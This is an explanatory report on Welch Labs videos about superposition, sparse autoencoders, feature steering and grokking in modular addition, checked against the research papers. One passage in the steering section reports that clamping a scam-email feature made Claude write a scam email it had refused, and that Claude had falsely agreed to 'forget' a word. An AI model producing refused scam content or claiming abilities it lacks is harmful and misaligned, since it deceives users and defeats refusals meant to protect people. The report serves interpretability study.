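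The lesson says only that Sanderson thinks the original result is impossible (and mistakenly gives the number of vectors as 100,000). In fact, there is a short proof. The Welch bound, which has nothing to do with Welch Labs, states that among *N* vectors of length 1 in *d* dimensions, some pair has a dot product of at least this size, ignoring its sign:

√((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

For 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, this is √(9,900/999,900), or about 0.0995. At least one pair must therefore be 5.7 degrees or more from perpendicular, no matter how the program arranges the vectors.

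Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, proves an equivalent result in a few lines, and a version of the argument needs only sums of squares:

1. Each vector has length 1, so the squares of its 100 coordinates add up to 1. For all 10,000 vectors together, they add up to 10,000.
2. Add up the squares separately for each coordinate. This gives 100 totals, which average 100.
3. Square every dot product, including each vector's dot product with itself, and add them all up. Multiplying this out and regrouping the terms shows that the sum is at least as large as the sum of the squares of those 100 totals.
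4. The sum of the squares of 100 numbers that average 100 is smallest when all of them equal 100. It is then 100 × 100² = 1,000,000.
5. The vectors' dot products with themselves account for 10,000 of this. The other 99,990,000 dot products, counting each pair in both orders, must supply at least 990,000, so their squares average at least 0.0099. The square root of that is 0.0995.

If every pair were within 1 degree of perpendicular, no squared dot product could be larger than about 0.0003. The sum of the squared dot products would be at most about 30,000, but the proof requires 990,000.

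The same sum shows that "a few pairs" is a big understatement. A squared dot product can't be larger than 1, so making up the difference takes at least about 960,000 of them. That is 480,000 pairs when each is counted once, or nearly 1% of all pairs. One arrangement that comes close to this minimum has 100 clumps of 100 vectors, with each clump lying along one of 100 perpendicular axes. Then 99% of the pairs are exactly perpendicular and the other 495,000 point the same way. This would look like a great success on a plot that cuts off the edges, even though it uses only 100 different directions.

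The program had almost no room to lower the average squared dot product. For random vectors in 100 dimensions, that average is already about 0.01, and no arrangement can bring it below 0.0099. The program could only bring most pairs closer to perpendicular by moving some much further from it.

By Alon's inequality, at most 103 vectors can be within 1 degree of perpendicular to each other in 100 dimensions, and 10,000 vectors would need at least 2,472 dimensions. The written lesson now describes nearly perpendicular as 85 to 95 degrees instead of 89 to 91. The demonstration would still fail with this wider range, because at most 412 vectors would fit in 100 dimensions.

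Luisto tried a similar approach, partly because of the video, but chose a penalty that grows without limit as two vectors approach the same line, so the optimization can't leave pairs at angles near 0 or 180 degrees. Luisto estimates that roughly 1,000 to 100,000 vectors can fit in 768 dimensions with a tolerance of 0.1.

### Checking the corrected figures

The written lesson also passes on several figures from a viewer, Nick Yoder. The counting argument with random signs provides a check on them:

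| Angles | Yoder's figure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 85° to 95° | 12,288 dimensions hold well over 40 billion vectors, likely more than 10¹⁷ | Correct: at least 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 85° to 95° | 116,000 dimensions hold well over 10¹⁰⁰ vectors, likely over 10¹⁶⁰ | Correct: at least 10¹⁹¹ |
| 89° to 91° | Nothing interesting happens until there are more than 250,000 dimensions | Wrong: 4,096 dimensions hold 8.4 million |

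The last check uses a construction instead of random vectors. It starts with the coordinate axes in 4,096 dimensions, then takes a vector whose entries are all +1/64 or −1/64. This vector has length 1, and its dot product with each axis is 1/64 or −1/64, so it is 0.9 degrees from perpendicular to every axis.

*Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (2008) describes how to build families of such vectors from error-correcting codes. In suitable dimensions *N*, the method gives N/2 + 1 sets of N perpendicular vectors, and the dot product between vectors from different sets is always ±1/√N. For 4,096 dimensions, it gives 2,049 sets of 4,096 vectors. GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions can be split into three perpendicular blocks of 4,096, which together can hold 25 million vectors, all within 0.9 degrees of perpendicular to each other.

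Yoder's threshold makes more sense for random vectors. At 1 degree, the counting argument above doesn't guarantee more vectors than dimensions until there are nearly 80,000 dimensions.

The lesson also calls 116,000 dimensions "within reason" for GPT-4 and similar models, but this is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's dimensions. The largest known figure in Luisto's list is 18,432, for Google's PaLM.

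The lesson's general claim holds despite the failed demonstration. Sanderson and Sun say that a space with ten times as many dimensions can store far more than ten times as many ideas. This is true with a 5-degree tolerance and the thousands of dimensions found in large language models, but not when going from 10 to 100 dimensions with a 1-degree tolerance, where the number of vectors rises from 10 to at most 103.

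### What the packing argument leaves out

A proof that many directions fit doesn't show that a trained network uses them. The video is careful to call superposition a hypothesis and says it might "partially" explain why larger models perform so well. The written lesson omits "partially" and says that models do benefit from nearly perpendicular directions, whereas the video says only that they "might benefit."

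Luisto compared the vectors that 13 language models store for their tokens. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the average cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) was 0.27, or about 74 degrees. In one version of Google's BERT it was 0.44. These vectors are mostly not close to perpendicular. But superposition is a claim about features, and a token's vector can combine several features. The vectors for "cat" and "dog" may both contain directions for animals, nouns and common words, which would make them similar even if all the underlying directions were perpendicular. Measuring angles between token vectors is therefore not enough to confirm or refute superposition.

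Finding right angles wouldn't settle the question either, since random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) reported that Google's Gemma-2B arranges concepts such as animal, mammal and dog in an orderly geometric hierarchy. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues) repeated parts of the analysis with random vectors and, after the same rescaling of the space, found the same right angles and the same geometric shapes for categories of animals. Those patterns are therefore not evidence that the model learned anything.

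The packing argument also considers only two features at a time, while a network may have many active at once. Suppose twelve features are active, each 85 degrees from the direction of a thirteenth, absent feature. Each adds 0.087 to the thirteenth's dot product, for a total of 1.05, so the absent feature looks fully present. Usually some contributions would be negative and cancel others, but a network that relied on this would sometimes be wrong.

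The number of features a network can use in practice depends much more on how many are active at the same time than on how much room the space has. The video doesn't discuss this. *How much superposition is there* calculates that 10 trillion random concept vectors in 8,192 dimensions would interfere with each other less than 100,000 would in GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

### Why it matters that features are rare

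Two years before the video, Elhage, Hume and colleagues, working mainly at Anthropic, had studied this question in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained tiny networks on made-up data, so they knew exactly what the features were.

Each input was a list of features, each of which was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress this list into a shorter one and then reconstruct the original. It used the same weights for both steps, added a bias and finished with a ReLU. The researchers penalised squared errors and gave some features more importance than others.

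The smallest case has two features and only one number in which to store them. The network can store the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one, so that their directions are exactly opposite:

| Features | Stored number | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, −0.3) | (0.3, 0) |

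When only one feature is active, the reconstruction is perfect because the ReLU sets the spurious negative value to zero, as it does with negative values in the Michael Jordan neuron. When both features are active, they partly cancel, and the network reconstructs both incorrectly.

The alternative is to store only the first feature and always guess the average for the second. If the two features are equally important and each is active 1% of the time, sharing the number produces about a hundredth as much expected error, because both are active at once in only one case in 10,000. If both are always active, sharing produces four times as much error. The two methods produce equal error when each feature is active about 57% of the time.

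Elhage and colleagues saw the same trade-off in larger networks. In one experiment, they gave a network 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 70% as important as the one before. The version without the ReLU always learned the five most important features and dropped the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when features were always active. As features became rarer, it began to store more than five, starting with less important ones. At first it arranged them in opposite pairs, like the two features in the table, and later in more complicated shapes. The pattern was similar with 80 features and 20 dimensions.

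Small networks could also compute with features in superposition, for instance to find absolute values. This led the researchers to suggest that a real network may be a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

But features in real text don't switch on independently. *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, a set of Stanford slides by Işık, describes a version with six features in three pairs, where the members of a pair are always active together. The network still used superposition when the pairs were rarely active. As they became active more often, it stopped representing the features separately and kept only the few combinations that varied most.

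These experiments show that training can produce superposition, which no packing theorem could show. They don't show how common it is in language models, and Elhage and colleagues said it was "very unclear" what carried over to real networks. To study this question, researchers have relied largely on sparse autoencoders, which Sanderson and Sun recommend to curious readers at the end of the lesson.

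### The hypothesis since the video

Superposition remains the standard working assumption. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) still calls it a hypothesis, but argues that models appear to need something like it because of how many concepts they must handle to write text.

Researchers have since become more precise about what "storing" a feature means. Işık distinguishes between representing features linearly and accessing them linearly. A model represents features linearly if its activation vector is a sum of their directions, each multiplied by how active the feature is. It can access a feature linearly if a single dot product recovers how active the feature is to within a small error.

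The second condition is stricter, because some stored features can be recovered only by a more complicated calculation over all of them together. It also matters more for the lesson's example, since each row of a perceptron takes one dot product. A feature that no dot product can pick out is little use to the next layer, even if the space has room for it. Yoder's figures for GPT-3 and larger models count the directions that fit, so they don't estimate how many ideas such a model can use.

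Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) question whether every feature is a single direction. Their paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, defines features that need two or more dimensions and can't be split into simpler parts. A group of dimensions doesn't qualify if its parts vary independently or are never active at the same time, because it is then several smaller features.

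The days of the week show why a two-dimensional feature might be useful to a model. If the days are seven points around a circle, Sunday sits next to Monday, and moving forward three days is a rotation. Seven unrelated directions could distinguish the days but wouldn't place neighboring days together. A circle needs two dimensions, and neither means much without the other, so someone who looked for one direction at a time could find both and still not see that together they represent the week.

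## How does Welch Labs explain sparse autoencoders and steering?

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that researchers train to rewrite another model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In *The Dark Matter of AI*, Welch Labs introduces the tool using Gemma, a family of Google language models whose weights anyone can download. This report takes the order of the video's topics from third-party notes, which consist of eight short paraphrases with timestamps and may well omit things Welch covered.

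### Gemma's layers and neurons

After introducing the dark matter comparison, Welch follows the residual stream through Gemma's 26 layers. The layer count matches Gemma 2 2B, for which Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) provides free sparse autoencoders.

Welch also explains instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model, which continues text, into an assistant. The distinction matters because researchers often train an autoencoder on one kind of text and use it on another. Anthropic studied the assistant Claude 3 Sonnet, its mid-sized model of early 2024, but trained the autoencoders on text without the chat formatting that the assistant normally receives.

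About six minutes in, Welch turns to polysemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a small language model, in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

According to the notes, Welch attributes neurons with several meanings to superposition, which is the usual explanation but not the only one. Bricken and colleagues first tried to avoid the problem by training models in which very few neurons were active at once, in some cases only one. This eliminated superposition, but a single neuron could still have more than one meaning.

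They show why training can favour a neuron with two meanings, using a neuron that is either on or off. Suppose every text belongs to one of four equally likely contexts, each with a different next word. If the neuron switches on only in context A, the model predicts that word correctly but has to guess among three words in the other contexts. Its average cross-entropy loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron switches on in both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the second neuron. This is partly why Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to build a model with readable neurons and decomposed a trained one instead.

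### How the autoencoder works

Interpretability researchers, whom the notes credit with developing sparse autoencoders, adapted an older idea called sparse dictionary learning. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Olshausen and Field, who used it to model how neurons in the brain might represent natural images.

A sparse autoencoder handles each activation *x* in two steps:

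1. The encoder has one row of weights for every feature in the dictionary. It takes the dot product of each row with *x*, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. The result for feature *i* is its strength, *f*ᵢ.
2. The decoder has one direction, *d*ᵢ, for every feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds everything up, along with another bias, to get a reconstruction: *x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*.

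Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights to lower this loss, while the language model itself stays unchanged:

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero. Researchers choose λ to set the penalty's weight. Anthropic also multiplies each strength in the penalty by the length of the feature's direction. Otherwise, the autoencoder could lower the penalty by making all the strengths tiny and all the directions long, without bringing more strengths to zero.

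A dictionary with three features in two dimensions is small enough to work through by hand. The directions are A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart (0.87 is √3/2, rounded). There is no bias, and the encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder.

| What is present | Activation | Dot products with A, B, C | Strengths after the ReLU | Reconstruction |
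|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × B | (−1, 1.73) | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 | (−1, 1.73) |
| 2 × B + 1 × A | (0, 1.73) | 0, 1.5, −1.5 | 0, 1.5, 0 | (−0.75, 1.30) |

The autoencoder recovers B exactly when only B is present, but when A is present too, the encoder's reading for A is zero. The dot product of A and B is −0.5, so B at strength 2 contributes −1 to that reading, cancelling the +1 from A itself. A also lowers the reading for B from 2 to 1.5. The squared reconstruction error is 0.75, a quarter of the activation's squared length.

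Different encoder weights wouldn't fix every such case. To read A correctly whatever else is present, the encoder would need a row of weights whose dot product is 1 with A and 0 with both B and C. This is impossible because the three directions add up to zero, so their dot products with any row must also add up to zero. The encoder is reliable only if features are rarely active together, the same condition that favoured superposition in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues.

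Sparsity also helps to choose between descriptions. A, B and C sum to zero, so adding one unit of each doesn't change the activation. Strengths of (1, 2, 0), (2, 3, 1) and (11, 12, 10) therefore all produce (0, 1.73) with zero reconstruction error. The penalty is proportional to the total strength, which is 3, 6 or 33, so it is lowest for (1, 2, 0), the description that was actually used to build the activation.

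But the penalty distorts the answer. With λ = 0.2, the perfect reconstruction of 2 × B has a loss of 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.40. Lowering the strength to 1.9 reduces the loss to 0.01 + 0.38 = 0.39, so training would move toward the slightly wrong value. Researchers call this shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believed that it significantly harmed their autoencoders.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids shrinkage by using a top-k rule, which dates from 2013. The encoder keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no penalty, only the reconstruction error. In the small example, top-k with *k* = 1 recovers 2 × B exactly but still misses A in the mixture.

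Nobody specifies which concepts the autoencoder should find. According to Google DeepMind, the hope is that the best way to rebuild activations from a few pieces is to find the features that the language model uses. But accurate reconstruction from a few pieces doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder has found those features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active feature, but it wouldn't explain anything.

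A more powerful method than a single layer of dot products might detect A in the mixture above. Bricken and colleagues chose the single layer because they worried that a stronger method could recover features the model itself cannot access. The single-layer encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own perceptron layers.

### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, which they call the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand." They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail.

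One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The feature would have been hard to notice by examining neurons, because only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those examples contained it. The neuron whose activity most closely matched the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

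The researchers also trained a second model from a different random starting point and found a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic feature. This makes it less likely that the Arabic feature was an accident of one training run. But the researchers picked this and their other detailed examples because they were easy to define. A program can easily check whether a character is Arabic, but checking whether a passage is about fantasy games is much harder.

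It was not clear whether the method would work on a commercial model with far more concepts. Within ten months, three companies had tried it:

| Research | Model | Source of the activations | Dictionary size | How features stay sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | One-layer transformer | 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 | ReLU and penalty |
| Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, halfway through | About 1, 4 and 34 million | ReLU and penalty |
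| Gao and colleagues, June 2024 | GPT-4 | Residual stream, five sixths of the way through | 16 million | Top-k |
| Google DeepMind, July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Every layer and its parts | Over 30 million in total | ReLU with a minimum threshold |

In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary and 65% of those in the largest were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. This left the largest dictionary with about 12 million working features out of 34 million.

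Gao and colleagues found that without preventive measures, up to 90% of features could die, meaning they stopped activating. To prevent this, they started the encoder and decoder with matching weights and added a loss term that trained dead features to predict the autoencoder's remaining error. In their largest autoencoder, trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens, only 7% of features were dead.

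According to the notes, Google DeepMind released over 400 autoencoders, while Anthropic and OpenAI scaled to millions of features. Both statements are correct, but the contrast could obscure the size of Google's collection, Gemma Scope, which has more than 30 million features in total. That is an average of only about 75,000 per autoencoder, and many probably overlap. The advantage of Gemma Scope is its coverage, which lets researchers follow a concept from layer to layer, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI each examined their large model at a single depth. Google DeepMind used computing power equal to about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly as much data as a million copies of English Wikipedia.

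The release also made Gemma practical for a video, because anyone can look up its features on the website Neuronpedia. Google DeepMind's introduction there describes modern AIs as "grown, not designed."

### Who decides what a feature means?

An autoencoder produces numbered features without names. To label one, researchers collect passages in which it is active and look for what they have in common. In one of Google DeepMind's examples, one feature is active on "hot" in "hot cakes" and "nail" in "hit the nail on the head", so it is apparently related to idioms.

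Because there are millions of features, researchers leave most of the labeling to language models, whose descriptions don't always match. Neuronpedia shows two different machine-written descriptions of one feature in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. The one from GPT-4o-mini is "references to Dark Matter in various contexts", which would make it a feature about a topic, and a viewer who saw only this label would have no reason to doubt it. According to the one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the feature is active on words that come before "Matter", "Voice", "End" and several others, which has little to do with physics.

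Templeton and colleagues tested their labels for four features with simple meanings by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 passages per feature, from 0 (the label is irrelevant) to 3 (the label fits cleanly). The labels fitted very well where the features were most strongly active, and less well where activations were weaker. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

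To get a more representative sample, they had Claude 3 Opus write explanations of 100 randomly chosen features and 100 randomly chosen neurons, then use them to predict when each would be active in new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features, which is good evidence that features are easier to interpret than neurons on average. But 100 features are fewer than one in 10,000 of those in even the smallest dictionary, so nearly all the features in these dictionaries have either no label or one that no person has checked.

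A label can also fit every passage the researchers looked at and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues warn of an "illusion" of interpretability and cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that predicted activity on every "stop" got a high score, because the score mostly measured how many of the feature's real activations the explanation caught and gave little weight to false positives. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

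Testing in the other direction, from a concept to its feature, is harder still. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), three Anthropic researchers report having Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 short passages for each of four concepts, then checking whether the matching feature was active. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to give a result. For the other three concepts, they found that the labels were imperfect descriptions and that several features seemed to share each broad topic.

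### Golden Gate Claude

In the notes, steering begins at about nine minutes, with demonstrations on both Claude and Gemma. The best-known example of steering is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic briefly opened to the public in May 2024. It brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in answers to unrelated questions. Bissell, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, opened a talk to engineers with this example.

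To steer a model in this way, researchers set the strength of one feature to a chosen value while the model runs. They keep everything else in the activation, including the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the change only adds or subtracts a multiple of the feature's direction. Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

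The effect was funny, but it also tested the label, which the researchers had based only on when the feature was active. An autoencoder could in principle pick up patterns in the text that the model never uses, and changing a feature of that kind should have had no such effect. Changing the bridge feature did what its label suggested, even in conversations that had nothing to do with bridges.

However, the experiment doesn't show how Claude normally uses the feature. No ordinary text would push it to ten times its maximum, and such a strong push can affect other features too. In the three-direction example, suppose the activation starts as 2 × B, or (−1, 1.73). Adding 5 × A changes it to (4, 1.73). Its dot product with B is now −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, so the encoder no longer detects B, even though the activation still includes 2 × B. This effect is weaker in a real model because the directions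 are nearly perpendicular, but it doesn't disappear.

A less famous feature makes a better case for the method. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python code, and Templeton and colleagues tested several explanations. The feature was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It wasn't active on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It was also active on code that divided by zero, and they concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code.

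Steering the feature up and down also supported this conclusion. When the researchers raised the feature while Claude was processing correct code, Claude produced a false error message. When they lowered the feature below zero for faulty code, Claude predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. Similarly, in the work on curve detectors in image networks, several different tests supported the same explanation.

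Some of the features seem relevant to safety. Setting a scam-email feature to ten times its maximum made Claude write a scam email, which it otherwise refused to do. When Claude falsely agreed to "forget" a word, raising an honesty feature made it admit that it couldn't. But Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of a deception feature, because a model trained on countless stories about betrayal should be expected to represent the idea even if it doesn't deceive anyone.

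According to the notes, researchers "discovered they can directly control model behavior" by clamping features from autoencoders. Researchers were already steering models before this by adding directions they had found in other ways, for instance by subtracting the average activation on one set of examples from the average on another. Templeton and colleagues tried a simple version of this with the few examples they had used to find their features, and it mostly failed to steer Claude. They didn't conclude that autoencoders are better in general, because these other methods normally use more examples. The autoencoder adds a ready-made list of directions, including some that nobody would have thought to look for.

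### What Olah meant by dark matter

The comparison in the video's title comes from "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", a short essay by Chris Olah in the July 2024 *Circuits Updates*. Olah starts with the largest Claude dictionary, in which he counts 13 million features. Some of these represent San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude also has information about individual coffee shops and street intersections, and Olah estimates that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places. If each place has its own feature, there must be at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary contains.

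Olah uses "dark matter" in its original, broad sense of something astronomers can't observe directly but whose influence they can see. He compares dictionary learning to a telescope. Early versions showed only the most common features, just as a weak telescope shows only the brightest stars, and better versions show rarer ones. Features that are active extremely rarely may remain out of reach, even if they are the vast majority.

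Templeton and colleagues had already measured part of this gap. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They also estimated that a dictionary with *N* working features is more likely than not to include a concept that appears at least about once per *N* tokens of training text. Finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore take about a billion working features. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that doing so in every layer with existing methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had.

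With this title, Welch puts the most important limit of the research at the start of the video instead of in a closing caveat. But the notes are less careful than Olah, defining dark matter as features that researchers haven't extracted "despite knowing they exist". Olah put a question mark in his title, wrote "may" and "presumably", and was arguing from what Claude knows. Claude could know about a coffee shop without having a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues explain that a model could represent New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state", and it could represent a coffee shop the same way.

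*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, uses "dark matter" differently in its abstract, to mean the part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. A dictionary that rebuilds New York City from two broader features lacks a specific feature but may produce no error, while shrinkage causes error even when every feature is present. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark could predict about half of the error vector from the original activation with a linear formula, so the error isn't just random noise.

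### Splitting features and imperfect copies

The telescope comparison works less well for another of the papers' findings. As dictionaries grow, a single feature often splits into several more specific ones. Claude's smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one two and the largest eleven. A better telescope can also reveal that one point of light is several stars, but there is a definite number of stars to find. Nobody knows whether the same is true of features, and Templeton and colleagues wonder whether finding all of them is "even the right frame". If the number depends partly on the dictionary size researchers choose, then 13 million isn't a count of Claude's concepts in the way a star catalogue is a count of stars.

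This relates to an ambiguity in the word "feature", which can mean something the language model represents or an entry in the autoencoder's dictionary. Anthropic's papers use it in both senses, while Gao and colleagues usually call the entries "latents". Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description. The notes use "human-understandable features" for what the autoencoders extract and don't mention splitting.

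They don't mention reconstruction error either. If the video also leaves it out, that is its most serious omission, because a dictionary might have excellent labels but still miss much of what the model does. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and then running the rest of the model. GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% as much compute.

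They also gave the same autoencoder a more flattering score of 98.2%, on a scale where deleting the activations counts as 0% and leaving them untouched counts as 100%. The two results are consistent, because deleting a whole layer's residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor copy looks good in comparison. Gao and colleagues recommend the comparison with computing power for this reason.

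Researchers are not even sure how to measure success. Training lowers a combination of error and total feature strength, but the goal is an accurate explanation, and Templeton and colleagues say they have no principled way to measure that or to decide how to balance error against sparsity. Google DeepMind has since extended the approach to Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but its interpretability team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has made fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

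## Is a network that adds numbers really the most complex model anyone understands?

The network in Welch Labs' *The most complex model we actually understand* only adds two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 50 + 80, which is 130, gives 17. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

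The network is a transformer with one round of attention and one perceptron. Welch based the code on notebooks by Neel Nanda and others, according to the video's description. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues had already worked out how such a network adds. Their network has 512 neurons and, judging by the sizes of its matrices, about 227,000 weights. GPT-3 has nearly 800,000 times as many, so if the video's title is right, the most complex model anyone fully understands is far smaller than the models behind chatbots.

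### Memorising first, generalising later

The network receives each number from 0 to 112 as a separate token, encoded as a list of zeros with a single 1. Nothing in this encoding indicates that the tokens are numbers, and the code for 5 is no more similar to the code for 6 than to the code for 90. The task amounts to filling in a table with 113 × 113 = 12,769 squares. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the squares and tested it on the rest.

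The network memorises its training examples within a few hundred steps but fails on other sums until thousands of steps later. In experiments by Nanda and colleagues, accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 steps. Researchers call this late jump grokking, a word from a Robert Heinlein novel.

Power, Burda and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, first reported the effect in *Grokking* (2022). In their most dramatic example, they trained a two-layer transformer on half the table for division modulo 97. It was almost perfect on that half within 1,000 steps but took nearly a million to do as well on the other half, and showed very little improvement there before step 100,000. For another operation, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the network never generalised within the allotted training, even with 95% of the table.

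The video has a chapter called "An Accidental Discovery at OpenAI". In the popular story of that discovery, a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop the training, and the network had learned the task by the time anyone looked. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) takes the story from a talk that team leader Alethea Power gave in September 2022. Welch couldn't reach the team for comment and points viewers to a recording instead. Power was in a position to know, but the story is still an anecdote, and none of the science depends on it.

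### Addition as rotation

The network places the numbers around a circle. For one of the frequencies in Welch's network, the angle for *x* is 8π*x*/113, so counting from 0 to 113 goes around the circle four times. The network stores each number's position as two values, the cosine and sine of its angle.

To add two numbers, it has to add their angles, but it has only their cosines and sines. Nanda and colleagues found that it gets around this with identities from school trigonometry. Writing *w* for the frequency, the procedure is:

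1. The embedding, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, supplies cos(*wx*), sin(*wx*), cos(*wy*) and sin(*wy*).
2. The attention and perceptron layers multiply these and combine the products. For instance, cos(*wx*)cos(*wy*) − sin(*wx*)sin(*wy*) equals cos(*w*(*x* + *y*)). A similar identity gives sin(*w*(*x* + *y*)).
3. The last matrices calculate a score for every possible answer *c*, which is cos(*w*(*x* + *y* − *c*)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

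With *x* = 50, *y* = 80 and *w* = 8π/113, the cosines are 0.125 and 0.492 and the sines are −0.992 and −0.871. The product of the cosines is 0.061 and the product of the sines is 0.864. The difference is −0.80, which is the cosine of the angle for 50 + 80 = 130. The angle for 17 has the same cosine because adding 113 turns the angle through exactly four full circles, so the network never has to subtract 113.

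According to third-party notes on the Welch Labs video, neurons in the perceptron show diagonal waves when their activations are plotted for every pair of inputs. Pairs with the same sum lie on the same diagonal, so a diagonal crest means that the neuron responds to a particular sum. A neuron that peaks where *x* + *y* is 65 also peaks where it is 178, because the two sums differ by 113, the modulus.

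But a wave at this frequency repeats about every 28 numbers, so a neuron that follows it closely would respond almost as strongly to a sum of 93 as to one of 65. The scores also repeat, so for 50 + 80, the correct answer, 17, scores 1 and a wrong answer, 45, scores 0.998.

The network solves this by using several frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' network used multiples of 2π/113, with the multipliers 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Welch's separately trained network doesn't have to use the same ones, since any of 56 distinct frequencies can do the job. If the five count equally (a simplification), the scores for 50 + 80 are:

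| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Frequency 14 gives 25 and 17 nearly the same score, but the other frequencies separate them. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 16 away from the correct one, and each has a total score of only 2.59.

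### Testing the explanation by removing parts

Waves in the activations suggest this procedure, but a network could contain waves that it doesn't use. Nanda and colleagues therefore ran ablations, in which they removed parts of the network or replaced them with what the explanation predicts. If the explanation is right, the replacements should barely affect the network's performance, and removing the waves should ruin it.

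| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas, each using one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the output | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions for the sines and cosines of the key frequencies in the neurons' activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of ln 113, or 4.73, so the network without its waves does worse than guessing. Deleting everything except the waves improves the network's performance, which suggests that the rest is mostly left over from training. These results are much stronger evidence than researchers have for most features in language models.

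The 433 neurons are the ones for which a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation in activation. That test left the other 79 neurons unchanged, so it doesn't show what they do.

### Excluded loss and the three phases

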